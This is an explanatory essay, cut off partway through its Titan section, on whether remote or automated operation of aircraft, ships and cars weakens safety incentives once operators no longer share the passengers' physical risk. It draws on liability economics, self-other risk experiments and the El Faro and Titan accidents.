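# Does removing humans who share the risk weaken safety incentives in automated systems?

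## What does it mean for an operator to share the risk?

Operators have a shared fate with the vehicle and the people in it when the same accident would physically harm them too. Airline pilots, train drivers and ships' masters have nearly always shared this risk, because for most of the history of transport nobody could steer a vehicle without being inside it. With radio links and automation, a person can now fly an aircraft or drive a car from a room on the ground, and software can do much of the work while a person watches. Apart from how good the technology is, this raises the question of whether people who cannot be hurt in a crash take less trouble to prevent one. Hobbs listed this among his field's unanswered questions in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a 2016 chapter on the human side of flying drones.

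An operator's personal stake is everything the operator could lose in an accident: life, health, job, licence, money and liberty. Shared fate is the part of that stake that covers life and health. A pilot who moves from the cockpit to a desk no longer risks injury or death in a crash, but can still lose the licence and the job and, in a bad case, go to prison. This remaining stake may be larger than it looks. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes the "moral crumple zone", the position of the person nearest to a system who is blamed for failures that a much wider organisation produced. Someone in that position has plenty of reason to fear an accident, though perhaps little power to prevent one. All of these fears are safety incentives, meaning reasons for a person or a company to spend effort or money on preventing accidents.

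A remote operator controls or supervises a vehicle from outside it, a role that covers very different jobs. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026), a paper on road traffic, separates remote driving from remote assistance by how people and software share the work of processing information. A person may replace the software, support it continuously, or help only when it fails or returns an uncertain result. A vehicle operates autonomously when software chooses and carries out control actions without human intervention, under stated conditions. An aircraft might fly autonomously in cruise but not on approach, with a remote operator standing by throughout.

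### One aircraft, three arrangements

The Cessna Caravan is a single-engine turboprop that carries around ten passengers or freight. It is a useful example because companies already fly it in more than one way. Ordinarily a pilot sits in the front left seat, hears the engine, feels the turbulence, has only one aircraft to think about, and would be in any crash along with the passengers.

In a second arrangement, the pilot works on the ground. AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that Reliable Robotics, which automates existing aircraft, flew a Caravan at the airport in Albuquerque, New Mexico, with a remote pilot in Mountain View, California. The remote pilot would not have been hurt in a crash, but a safety pilot on board could have been.

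In a third arrangement, software flies the aircraft and a person on the ground supervises, possibly watching several at once. Joby Aviation sent an autonomous Caravan across the United States while a ground operator monitored it, and the company said the safety pilot on board made no control inputs on the eastbound crossing. Wisk Aero, which is developing a pilotless air taxi, ran a simulation with NASA in which one supervisor oversaw three aircraft on fixed routes around San Francisco Bay and spoke to air traffic controllers for all of them (Ryan, 2026, *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*).

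Passengers in China already fly without a pilot. Daleo (2026) noted in *China's EHang Is 'Fast Tracking' Autonomous Air Taxis Globally* that the EHang EH216-S holds the world's first design approval for a pilotless electric passenger aircraft that takes off vertically. Moran (2026) reported in *The flying taxi has been "five years away"* that tickets for sightseeing flights in pilotless two-seaters were on sale in two Chinese cities. By December 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not approved the design of any electric vertical-take-off aircraft, piloted or pilotless.

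### Four changes at once

Taking the Caravan's pilot off the aircraft reduces the pilot's personal stake in a safe flight. Shively, Hobbs and colleagues (2015), in *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, wrote for a panel of the International Civil Aviation Organization that remote pilots in an emergency are "exposed to virtually no safety hazards", while the general public bears the risk. They were considering aircraft with nobody on board. Carrying passengers widens the gap between the person deciding and the people in danger. Whether this matters depends on whether people take better care when their own lives are at stake, which is plausible but needs testing.

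Moving the pilot off the aircraft also removes most sensory cues, which are the motion, sound, smell and outside view that tell a person on board how the vehicle is behaving. Hobbs points out that a remote pilot cannot hear hail on the fuselage, smell a fire, feel turbulence or notice ice on the windshield. One pilot described commanding an aircraft to level off and realizing that the throttle had stuck only when the display showed the aircraft 300 feet too high. Another was apparently unaware, shortly before a crash, that the aircraft was upside down. A command sent by satellite can also take a second or more to produce a visible result on the pilot's screen. Remote drivers of cars face similar problems. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), a study of driving data from Las Vegas, found that delay and the lack of physical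 feedback affected both their perception and their control.

Remote pilots may also struggle to stay attentive. A pilot supervising automation from a quiet room may have almost nothing to do for hours and then a great deal to do in a minute. Hobbs cites research on US Air Force Predator pilots that found high levels of boredom and chronic fatigue, with the control station itself a major contributor. He told Flight Safety Australia that people are not very good at monitoring automation when little is happening.

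When a supervisor oversees three aircraft, trouble on one draws attention away from the other two. Wisk and NASA therefore measured how quickly their supervisors answered controllers, how long tasks waited, how well supervisors understood the situation, and how heavy their mental workload was. Such trials have become relevant because regulators' views have shifted somewhat. In 2013 the FAA said that no pilot would control more than one remotely piloted aircraft at a time in civil airspace, and that it would not permit autonomous operations there.

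Felt distance, or how far away and unreal the people who could be hurt seem to the operator, is the hardest of the four to measure. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) tested an interface for directing autonomous cars with high-level commands. The interface showed the car from outside, as many driving games do, and three participants worried that remote operators might treat the work as a game. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people controlled one robot nearby and another 10,000 kilometres away. They rated controlling the distant robot as slightly more like a video game (4.17 versus 4.88, on a scale where 1 meant a video game). But the distant robot also felt less responsive, which could by itself make the task seem less real.

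Longo draws on research with drone operators to argue that physical distance does not reliably produce moral or psychological distance. Sensors can show an operator people in danger up close while leaving the operator no direct way to help them. A person can therefore care intensely about an outcome without having a physical stake in it, which is one good reason to distinguish felt distance from personal stake.

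### Reading the accident record

Suppose an airline moved all its Caravan pilots to the ground and its accident rate doubled. All four changes would have reached the same pilots on the same day, and each could have contributed to the extra accidents, as could anything else that differed, such as new equipment. Without further information, nobody could tell how much each of these five causes contributed. The causes may also compound one another, since a bored pilot is less likely to catch a fault that makes no sound.

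Remotely piloted aircraft have crashed more often than conventional ones, but it is hard to say why, in large part because their equipment also differs. Hobbs attributes some of the difference in crash rates to uncertificated components, a lack of backup systems, and control stations designed with too little thought for the people using them. One pilot in a hurry meant to lower the landing gear but shut down the engine because the two switches were next to each other, a design flaw that the pilot's fear of death would not have fixed.

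Writers on shared fate sometimes treat these causes as one. In *Remote control*, a 2021 article on remotely piloted airliners and air taxis, Joslin reports that remote pilots manoeuvre less aggressively when their control station gives them a sense of motion. He calls this a sensation of shared fate and recommends adding vibration, engine noise and even smoke smells to create a "virtual" version of it. These may well be good ideas, but a moving seat only restores a sensory cue and perhaps makes the pilot feel less distant. It doesn't change what the pilot stands to lose, so the finding fits an explanation based on cues at least as well as one based on danger.

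An improved safety record would be just as ambiguous. If automation prevented ten crashes and the operators' lack of personal risk caused two, the fleet would have eight fewer crashes even though the operators' incentive had weakened.

### Whose danger the operator shares

An accident can hurt the operator, others on board, and third parties outside the vehicle, such as pedestrians, other crews and people on the ground. An operator who shares the danger to one group does not necessarily share the danger to the others.

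Suppose a pilot is flying parcels alone in a Cessna Caravan when the engine fails over a town. The pilot's best chance of survival may be to land in a park where people are walking. The pilot and the people below are both fully exposed to the risk, but their interests can conflict.

Control can pass mid-flight from an operator who shares the passengers' danger to one who does not. Joslin considers an airliner with a single pilot in the cockpit and a backup on the ground, who takes over if the first pilot collapses. The pilot in the cockpit has the same reason as the passengers to want a safe landing, but the backup makes decisions without being exposed to the same danger.

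A remote pilot can endanger third parties without sharing the danger. CHIRP (2025), a confidential safety reporting programme, carried an account of a British accident in which a drone veered off during a test of new flight software and struck two parked light aircraft. Both were empty, but anyone sitting in them would have been in danger from the collision, while the remote pilot was not. The accident has no simple explanation, since the software commanded too much thrust and the investigation found technical, procedural and human factors behind it.

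Pilots on board share some of the danger to third parties, because a mid-air collision can kill both crews. They share much less of the danger to people in houses under the flight path. Moving the pilot off the aircraft could even make those people safer. Hobbs describes a "manned mindset", the pilot's habit of trying to save the aircraft and its occupants, and notes that it may not carry over to an aircraft with nobody inside. A remote pilot can choose to destroy an empty aircraft in an open field, a choice that would endanger a pilot on board.

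### The operator and the company

The company that designs, staffs and maintains the system makes many of the decisions on which safety depends, such as how many aircraft each supervisor watches, how often mechanics inspect the engine and whether there is a second radio link. The company itself was never in physical danger. It can lose aircraft, customers, lawsuits and its permission to operate, whether the pilot is on board or on the ground. But its staff may push back less when the pilot is on the ground, because a pilot about to board a Caravan with a rough-running engine has a stronger personal reason to refuse the flight than a remote pilot does.

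Company and operator incentives can conflict in an emergency. Shively and colleagues describe a partly disabled drone whose pilot can either destroy it at little risk to others or try to save it by flying over people to a runway. They warn that insurance on the aircraft, cargo or equipment might influence the choice. If it did, a financial arrangement would affect a decision about strangers' safety, whatever the pilot personally had to lose. Money also affects staffing. NASA is studying remote supervision partly in response to operating costs and a shortage of pilots, and Hobbs observed that companies could outsource piloting to almost anywhere in the world, as airlines have done with maintenance.

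American regulators have proposed placing much of the burden on the organisation. Under a draft rule of August 2025 for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, the FAA would require certified operators to appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who would watch the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. The company would need a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. The FAA reasoned that the industry relies on technology partly because a drone has no responsible person on board who can keep the flight safe (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the rule was still under review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

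Organisations can take great care over an aircraft that carries no one. Before its Ikhana drone monitored wildfires in the western United States in 2007, NASA identified more than 280 places where the aircraft could make an emergency landing or crash.

### What would count as evidence

The claim is that vehicles become less safe when their operators no longer share the risk, because the incentive to prevent accidents is weaker. The ideal evidence would come from operators who do the same task with the same displays, workload and training, and who differ only in whether they can get hurt. If the exposed operators consistently took fewer risks, their personal stake would be the obvious explanation. Researchers cannot easily endanger people to make this comparison, so they have to infer the cause from the kind of error. A weaker incentive should appear in choices, such as taking off in bad weather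 or skipping a check. Missing sensory cues should appear as faults that operators notice late, and poor attention as lapses that increase with the hours on watch or the number of aircraft. The claim would therefore gain support if remote operators with good displays and a single aircraft knowingly accepted more risk than pilots on board, or if a company cut maintenance or staffing once its crews were no longer on board to object.

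The claim would be weaker if the difference in accidents disappeared when designers restored the cues and fixed the controls while the operator stayed on the ground, or if remote operators turned down risky flights as often as pilots on board do. Cases of pilots taking fatal risks with their own lives would show that sharing the risk is an unreliable protection, although it might still help on average. A study that finds no difference would count against the claim only if it had enough participants or flights to detect a difference worth worrying about.

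## Why would personal danger make an operator more careful?

The usual answer is self-preservation. Elsayed (2023), in *MASS*, an article for the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, set out the argument for ships while the International Maritime Organization was drafting rules for vessels that sail without crews. Elsayed, a captain himself, worried particularly about trial voyages that might carry technicians, scientists or software developers but nobody able to take command. His argument runs roughly as follows:

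1. People want to stay alive and uninjured, and this strongly affects what they do.
2. At sea, it makes masters cautious. They refuse to leave port in bad weather, and they turn offshore vessels back in the middle of a job when they fear for the ship or the people on board, themselves included.
3. This caution comes on top of whatever the master's legal responsibilities produce, and it is the most powerful factor in preventing accidents.
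4. On a ship without a crew, it would be weaker or absent.

Elsayed concludes that the risks will increase.

Elsayed claims that people's desire to live prevents accidents more powerfully than anything else. This goes well beyond the uncontroversial point that people want to live, and he supports it with a single citation and no accident figures. He also says that the subject needs further research, which seems right.

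Seafarers do sometimes refuse to take risks, but it is hard to tell how much personal danger influences them. CHIRP Maritime's *MFB 82* (2026), a bulletin of seafarers' confidential reports, describes two cases in which standing firm prevented an unsafe outcome. But a master who stays in port protects the crew, the cargo, the ship, and their own licence and life, so the decision doesn't show which of these mattered most. A master on shore would still have most of these reasons to refuse. Personal danger doesn't guarantee a refusal either. CHIRP also reported welding in a tanker's forepeak, a space in the bow, apparently without any precautions. The crew's own safety was at stake, but a superintendent's presence may have discouraged them from intervening.

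A weaker motive to be careful is also not enough to support Elsayed's conclusion, because automation may prevent more accidents than the weaker motive causes. His argument is strongest when someone on shore controls a ship that carries technicians or passengers.

### A ten-dollar check

Economists have a simple model of this kind of decision. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, imagined a person who might injure others and who chooses how much care to take. Care costs *x*, in effort or inconvenience that the person values in dollars. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as care increases, but each extra unit of care helps less than the one before. If an accident causes a loss *L*, the best level of care for society as a whole minimizes

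*x + p(x)L*,

the cost of care plus the expected loss. At the minimum, one more dollar of care would reduce the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Below that level, extra care is worth more than it costs, and above it the extra care is wasted.

An operator who thought only of herself would solve the same problem but replace the loss *L* with *H + qF*, where *H* is the physical harm she would suffer, *q* is the chance that someone punishes her after an accident, and *F* is the size of the punishment. *H* may be her life if she is a pilot on board, but it is zero if she flies remotely and risks only punishment.

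A hypothetical example shows how much personal danger can matter. A pre-flight check takes effort that a pilot values at $10 and reduces the chance of a fatal crash by 1 in 100,000. If she is on board and values her life at $10 million, the check is worth $100 to her on average, so she does it. If she flies the plane from the ground instead, a crash would give her a 50% chance of losing $200,000, everything she owns. Her expected loss in a crash is then $100,000, so the check is worth only $1 to her and she skips it.

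| Pilot | Expected personal loss in a fatal crash | Value of the check to her | Does she do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On board, values her life at $10 million | $10 million | $100 | Yes |
| Remote, 50% chance of losing $200,000 | $100,000 | $1 | No |
| Remote, certain to lose $200,000 | $200,000 | $2 | No |
| Remote, at the break-even point | $1 million | $10 | Indifferent |

Self-interest alone would make the remote pilot do the check only if her expected punishment reached $1 million, five times what she owns. If she had a 50% chance of escaping punishment, the fine would have to be $2 million.

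The pilot on board doesn't have the right incentive either, because sharing the risk gives her a reason to protect only her own life, however many passengers she carries. If she carries ten passengers who also value their lives at $10 million each, the check is worth $100 to her and $1,000 to them in total. If the check took far more work, equivalent to $500 of her effort, she would skip it, even though it would be worth $1,100 to everyone on the aircraft.

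Shavell distinguishes how carefully people do an activity from whether they do it at all. Elsayed's master who stays in port is deciding whether to sail at all, and the same arithmetic applies. If a flight in poor weather earned the pilot a $50 bonus but added 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a fatal crash, the pilot on board would face $100 in expected harm and stay on the ground, while the remote pilot would face $1 and fly.

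### More than she can pay

Lawyers call people "judgment-proof" when they cannot pay the full amount a court orders. Shavell's example is someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident like one that causes $30,000 of harm, because no court can collect the rest. In his model, if people are liable for every accident they cause, those with very few assets take no care, and care increases with assets above that level.

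The remote pilot is in this position. Whether her crash kills one passenger or ten, she can lose only $200,000. Shavell (2005) restated the problem for individuals, who will also engage in dangerous activities too often, and suggested that many of the conclusions should hold for companies. In his earlier paper, he imagined an electricity company with $100 million in assets building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage. A small air-taxi firm with leased aircraft and little cash could face a milder version of the same incentive.

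The standard of liability makes some difference. Suppose the chance of a crash is 2 in 100,000 without the check and 1 in 100,000 with it. Under strict liability, the pilot pays for any crash she causes, so halving the risk gains her $1. Under a negligence rule, she pays only if she was careless, so the check also protects her from liability for the remaining crashes and gains her $2. Shavell shows that this stronger incentive leads some people to take proper care even though they could not pay for the whole loss. But $2 is still far too little to persuade this pilot, for whom the check costs $10. Prison could be a stronger threat because it doesn't depend on what she owns, although Shavell notes that criminal punishment is costly for society too.

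Lack of assets can occasionally make people too careful rather than too careless. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses when people who cannot pay for the harm they cause spend too much on preventing it. For example, a company close to bankruptcy might buy safety equipment with money that its victims would otherwise collect. This is less relevant to a pilot, because being careful in the cockpit mostly takes effort rather than money.

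Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the losses from failure, and insurance is the classic case. In Shavell's model, if the law forces people to buy full liability insurance and the insurer can't see how careful they are, they take no care at all. If the insurer can see this and sets the premium accordingly, they take the right amount. Moving a pilot to the ground resembles giving her free, complete insurance against bodily harm, however carelessly she flies.

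The comparison with insurance also suggests why observation matters so much. The $2 million fine was so large because it applied only after a crash, and a skipped check causes a crash only once in 100,000 flights. If an employer instead caught half of all skipped checks and charged the pilot $20 each time, her expected penalty for skipping a check would be $10, equal to the cost of doing it. She could easily afford that fine, and the employer could impose it without waiting for a crash.

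Employers and insurers can enforce only the care that they can specify and verify. An employer can see whether a pilot completed a checklist, but it is much harder to see whether she was thinking about the weather. Shavell similarly distinguishes safety devices, which insurers can often verify cheaply, from people's behaviour, which they often can't. His example is an insurer that cannot tell how well a nuclear operator trains its staff. A pilot on board has a reason to be careful even in ways that nobody can check, because a crash would hurt her whether or not anyone could have foreseen her mistake.

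### What the arithmetic leaves out

Few pilots would skip a check that might save ten people just because doing it gained them only a dollar. In the model, the operator cares about nobody else, and conscience, professional duty and mistakes about the odds are left out.

The calculation can also include conscience. If the remote pilot would give up $900,000 to avoid having killed her passengers, her expected loss in a crash rises from $100,000 to $1 million, and she reaches the break-even point. Many people would probably give up more. But feeling distant could weaken her conscience even if her legal position stayed the same. Longo's argument about drone operators gives some reason to doubt that this always happens.

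Professional duty can instead make care less of a burden. A pilot who has run the same checklist every working day for twenty years may find skipping an item more uncomfortable than completing it. The $10 of effort then falls to zero, and she will do the check for even a tiny benefit. A new remote operator who has never flown might not have the habit, but that would be because of differences in training rather than exposure to danger.

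Personal danger motivates people to guard only against hazards they believe in, so the pilot on board may skip a worthwhile check if she misjudges the odds. If she values her life at $10 million and the check costs $10, she will do it only if she thinks it prevents at least one fatal crash per million flights. In the example it prevents ten, but she has no easy way to discover that. If she skipped the check on 5,000 flights, she would have about a 95% chance of never crashing as a result, and she could then sincerely conclude that the check was pointless.

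Because of these omissions, the table's figures of $100 and $1 overstate the gap between the two pilots, though some gap may remain. A conscientious remote pilot might do every check on the list and still give slightly less thought to a doubtful weather forecast than she would if she were on board.

### Deciding for other people

Experiments offer little support for a general tendency to take more risks when only someone else would suffer the consequences, as we would expect if people cared mainly about themselves. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies, with 7,576 participants in total, that compared choices people made for themselves with choices they made for someone else. The average difference was almost zero (g = 0.009, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.11). Here *g* is the difference in standard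 deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small.

The average difference was zero, but the results varied widely by type of decision. People took more risk for others than for themselves in decisions about relationships, such as whether a friend should ask someone out (g = 0.57), and less risk for others in medical decisions (g = −0.30). Batteux and colleagues found no overall difference in decisions about money, although people took less risk for others when every option involved a loss.

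A second meta-analysis, Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020), found that people on average take slightly more risk when deciding for others than for themselves (d = 0.10 on a similar scale). But Mayiwar's *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (2025) reports that Polman and Wu also found effects between −0.66 and −0.78 in studies of high-stakes imaginary scenarios. The negative sign would mean that people were considerably more cautious when deciding for others.

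The medical studies are perhaps the most relevant to transport because lives are at stake and the person deciding is often a professional. In *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, Ubel and colleagues (2011) surveyed American primary care physicians. Each physician was given a case with two treatments, one of which offered a better chance of survival but a risk of unpleasant side effects. The physicians were randomly assigned to say either what they would choose as the patient or what they would recommend to a patient. In a colon cancer case with 242 physicians, 37.8% of those choosing for themselves picked the deadlier treatment, compared with 24.5% of those making a recommendation. In a bird flu case with 698 physicians, the figures were 62.9% and 48.5%.

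So the physicians gave more weight to survival when choosing for a patient than when choosing for themselves. That doesn't necessarily make their decisions for patients better, because a person can reasonably accept a higher risk of death to avoid years of serious side effects. Ubel told American Medical News (2011) that he would expect doctors' recommendations to be more dispassionate, and therefore better, in some cases but not all.

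Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) studied decisions about physical safety in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*. In their first experiment, 270 American students considered everyday situations such as riding in a taxi with a drunk driver or leaving a broken smoke detector in place. Those deciding for themselves chose the risky option 30.5% of the time, compared with 18.0% for those deciding for a friend. Students were more cautious for friends in all eight safety scenarios, although some of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. In a second experiment, 312 students considered a flu outbreak, a radioactive bomb and hand washing, and were again more cautious for friends.

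Stone and colleagues attribute this to social norms. People deciding for others tend to choose what they think one should choose, which in matters of safety is usually the cautious option, while inconvenience and temptation have more influence on decisions people make for themselves. A third group of students predicted that their friends would take the risky option 32.4% of the time, so those deciding for a friend were not simply guessing what the friend would do.

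If this explanation is right, remote operators with a strong professional norm of caution might be at least as careful with passengers' safety as with their own. However, Stone and colleagues deliberately chose scenarios in which people approved of caution. In a control room where staff mostly admired colleagues for keeping to the timetable, the norm could make operators less careful.

Professionals may also behave differently from students. Mayiwar ran four experiments with 1,337 Norwegian participants, including financial advisers, local government leaders and hospital leaders. Participants chose between safe and risky options in imaginary decisions about pensions, layoffs and salaries, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. There was no consistent difference between the risks they took for themselves and those they took for others. The three smaller experiments could reliably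 detect only differences of about 0.36 to 0.39 standard deviations or larger, so they could have missed a modest effect. None of the decisions involved physical danger.

### When losses are real

Experiments with real money support Elsayed somewhat better. In *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues paid a random sample of Danes according to the gambles they chose. People took more risk for others than for themselves when losses were possible, but made the same choices for both when nobody could lose money. Andersson and colleagues think that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, weakens when people choose for others because another person's loss provokes less emotion. A remote pilot might likewise feel less strongly about the prospect of a crash.

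But the same experiment provides some evidence against the idea that shared fate makes people more careful. One group made choices that affected both themselves and other people, which is roughly the position of a pilot on board. According to Lund University, this group chose in the same way as people who decided only for others. They were less cautious than people playing for themselves alone, even though their own money was at stake. Participants could lose very little, so the result doesn't show that risking her own life makes no difference to how a pilot flies. Still, few experiments come closer to comparing a shared stake with no stake.

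Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2015), in *Responsibility effects in decision making under risk*, also studied people whose choices affected both themselves and someone else. These people were more cautious than people deciding only for themselves when they had an even chance of winning money, but slightly more willing to take risks when they stood to lose it. Responsibility for another person therefore changed the choices of people who already had a stake.

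Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on who the other person is and how the decider learns the odds. *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* found that when choices had real consequences, people decided differently for a stranger than for themselves, but not for a friend. A remote pilot's passengers will nearly always be strangers. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, found that people were more cautious for others when they learned the odds from experience, but not when they also had a written description of the odds. Pilots learn about risk both ways, so it's hard to say which result should apply to them.

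Safety depends on how closely operators pay attention as well as how willing they are to gamble. Rigoli, Preller and Dolan (2018) found that people gambled more with an anonymous stranger's money than with their own. Choices made for the stranger also tracked the value of the options less closely, but only among participants who said they wanted to distribute rewards unequally. This could be a sign of less careful thought. Mayiwar describes two earlier studies of effort with opposite results. In one, people looked at more information when deciding for someone else about things like job options, and in the other they processed more information when choosing lotteries for themselves.

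### How far this applies to operators

The stakes in these experiments were small or imaginary. Batteux and colleagues note that nearly all the money studies used two- or three-digit amounts, and that participants were often paid only single-digit amounts. The medical and relationship decisions were hypothetical. Batteux and colleagues found no difference between real and hypothetical money decisions, but that is weak evidence about decisions in which someone could die.

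A bigger problem with these experiments is that the decider usually gave up nothing by being cautious. A student who tells a friend not to get into the drunk driver's taxi doesn't have to find another way home, and a physician who recommends the safer treatment won't suffer its side effects. The person facing the danger also bears the burden of avoiding it, and the decider only weighs one against the other. By contrast, a remote pilot who diverts to another airport may have to work late and explain the delay to a manager, while the passengers get most of the safety benefit. Moral hazard arises when one person bears the burden of taking care and another benefits, so we can't learn much about it from experiments in which the same person does both.

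Accountability may also explain some of the caution. Batteux and colleagues cite an investment experiment in which people took more risk with others' money than with their own, but the difference disappeared when they were held accountable for their choices. They also cite research in which doctors made more conservative choices for patients than for themselves because they feared legal consequences. In the model's terms, those doctors were responding to *qF*, the chance of punishment times its size. An operator whose company examines every incident might be careful for the same reason.

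The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that people readily gamble with strangers' lives once their own are safe. They don't rule out that people put slightly less effort into preventing accidents that can't hurt them. That possibility matters more for remote operation, because flying involves many small, tedious precautions and few dramatic gambles.

### When protecting oneself endangers others

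Self-preservation protects other people only when their interests coincide with the operator's. A captain who waits out a storm in port keeps everyone on board safe. But the crew of a large tanker might hardly feel a collision with a small yacht, so concern for their own safety may give them little reason to avoid one. A pilot whose engine fails over a town might survive by landing in a busy park, which puts the pilot's interests in direct conflict with those of the people below.

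Suppose, again with invented figures, that landing in the park rather than at another site reduces that pilot's own chance of death by 1 percentage point but increases a bystander's by 5 points. If both value their lives at $10 million, then in the model she gains $100,000 by choosing the park and the bystander loses $500,000. Fear of death pushes her towards the worse option, although conscience or the law may hold her back. A remote pilot flying the same aircraft empty would not have that temptation.

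Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, similarly saw a potential safety advantage in armed robots having no life to lose. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that they need not put self-preservation first, if they have that drive at all. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a fast-approaching car because waiting could be fatal, even though the driver may be a frightened civilian. A robot could wait until it was sure, and a commander could sacrifice it if necessary.

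His argument depends on what replaces fear. Leaving self-preservation out of a machine removes one reason for it to shoot, but designers still have to build in restraint, and an army with expensive robots might prefer them to defend themselves. The argument also applies only partly to transport, because sacrificing a robot costs money, whereas sacrificing an air taxi could kill four passengers. And avoiding a crash usually protects both the people on board and the people outside, so nobody has to choose between them.

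Removing the driver may not remove self-preservation from the decision. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 Americans about driverless cars. In one, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet participants generally preferred a car that protected its passengers when they imagined buying one for themselves. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers for the greater good. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

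These were opinions about imaginary and very rare accidents, so they are weak evidence of what people would buy. But they suggest that self-preservation could still influence how a car behaves when no one is driving it. A driver may swerve on instinct at the last second to save herself, but a buyer can act on the same preference months earlier by choosing a car that puts its occupants first, and manufacturers have a commercial reason to offer one. Pedestrians have no comparable influence over the design because they aren't the customers.

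## Does having one's own life at stake prevent bad decisions?

Personal danger isn't enough to make an operator's judgment safe. Accident investigators have documented several cases in which the person in charge ignored warnings and died with everyone else. The self-preservation argument doesn't depend on danger being enough, or on the claim that judgment can't be safe without it. Testing that second claim means looking at people who make life-and-death decisions from a desk.

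### El Faro

El Faro was a 40-year-old American cargo ship that sailed every week from Jacksonville, Florida, to San Juan, Puerto Rico. On 1 October 2015 it sank near the Bahamas in Hurricane Joaquin, and all 33 people on board died. Investigators know a good deal about what the captain was thinking because the ship's voyage recorder, which was later recovered, held more than 26 hours of data and bridge conversation.

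The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) led the investigation. According to its report, *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017), the master knew about the storm, Joaquin, before he sailed. When an off-duty officer texted him about it and asked his plan, he replied that he would take the normal direct route and that the storm should stay to the north. The officer reminded him of routes through the Bahamas he could use if necessary. The next morning the master turned slightly south, expecting to pass about 65 nautical miles from the eye. The master of a sister ship emailed him that the hurricane was strengthening and moving south-west, and that the sister ship had recorded a 100-knot gust. Coast Guard aircraft broadcast two hurricane warnings. When a sailor asked whether they might turn around, the master said no.

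The master left the bridge at about 8 p.m. Shortly after 11 p.m., the third mate phoned him to say that by 4 a.m. the ship would be 22 nautical miles from the centre of a storm with 100-knot winds, and suggested heading south. The second mate phoned at 1:20 a.m. with a similar suggestion. Both times the master kept to his course and didn't come up to look at the forecast. When he returned to the bridge soon after 4 a.m., he said he had slept "like a baby". About two hours later the ship lost propulsion.

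He was partly relying on old information. He preferred a weather program that showed the storm on a map, but its data were usually about six hours older than the text bulletins that reached the bridge. He didn't download the file sent at 11:02 p.m. until 4:45 a.m., when its information was about 12 hours old. The NTSB thinks he probably didn't realize that the bulletins were more current. It also suggests that he had decided Joaquin would turn north, and that surviving storms off Alaska and in the North Atlantic had made him overconfident.

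The captain's career may have given him a reason to take the risk, even though his own life was at stake. The safer route would have added 160 nautical miles, and customers expected southbound cargo on time. He had applied for a position on one of the company's new ships and didn't know whether he would get it. On the recording, he and the chief mate both thought they were in line to lose their jobs. The NTSB found no direct evidence that the operator, TOTE, had pressed him to keep to the schedule, but concluded that the schedule could have influenced him. He asked to take the longer route on the way home, when the schedule had some slack.

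The NTSB attributed the sinking to the master's insufficient action to avoid the hurricane, his use of outdated weather information and his delay in mustering the crew. It also blamed poor teamwork on the bridge and TOTE's inadequate oversight and safety management. Professional Mariner lists further factors from the same finding, including flooding through an open hatch and damaged piping, and a loss of propulsion from low oil pressure.

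None of this suggests that the master didn't care whether he lived. He saw little to fear because he expected to pass well clear of the eye. But his own safety also gave him a reason to check whether he was right, which only required getting out of bed and reading a bulletin.

The mates are in some ways a more troubling example, because they did believe in the danger. The second mate emailed her mother that they were heading straight into a hurricane, and a sailor on watch had laid out his survival suit. Yet when the mates phoned the master, they raised their concerns only through hints and suggestions. The third mate, who had earlier wondered aloud whether he himself was "being a Chicken Little", told the master he might want to look at the forecast. The NTSB attributes this to trust in the master's experience and to the habit of deference at sea. It cites a NASA study in which junior airline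 crew raised concerns about a hypothetical thunderstorm in similarly indirect terms that were unlikely to change the senior pilot's mind.

Airlines have tried to solve this problem with rules and training. If a first officer calls for a go-around, the captain has to abandon the landing without argument. TOTE's safety system required similar training for bridge crews, but the company had deleted the section on it from the latest version of its training document.

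Being on board can also impair judgment once danger arrives. FreightWaves' *USCG report blames El Faro sinking on vessel captain, crew and owner* (2017) quotes a separate Coast Guard inquiry, which found that anxiety, fatigue and the ship's motion had degraded the crew's decisions and physical performance. A master on shore would not have felt the motion and might have been less afraid, but by then the most important decisions had already gone wrong.

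### Titan

Stockton Rush was the chief executive of OceanGate, a company that sold dives to the wreck of the Titanic. He was piloting its submersible Titan on 18 June 2023 when the carbon-fibre hull imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing him and the four others on board.

Rush had received warnings for more than five years. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), OceanGate's director of marine operations objected to testing the first hull at Titanic depth with people inside. OceanGate fired him, and sued him after he complained to the federal workplace safety agency. In 2018 more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to follow the industry's established safety practices. They never officially sent the letter, but Rush received a draft and phoned its originator to complain.

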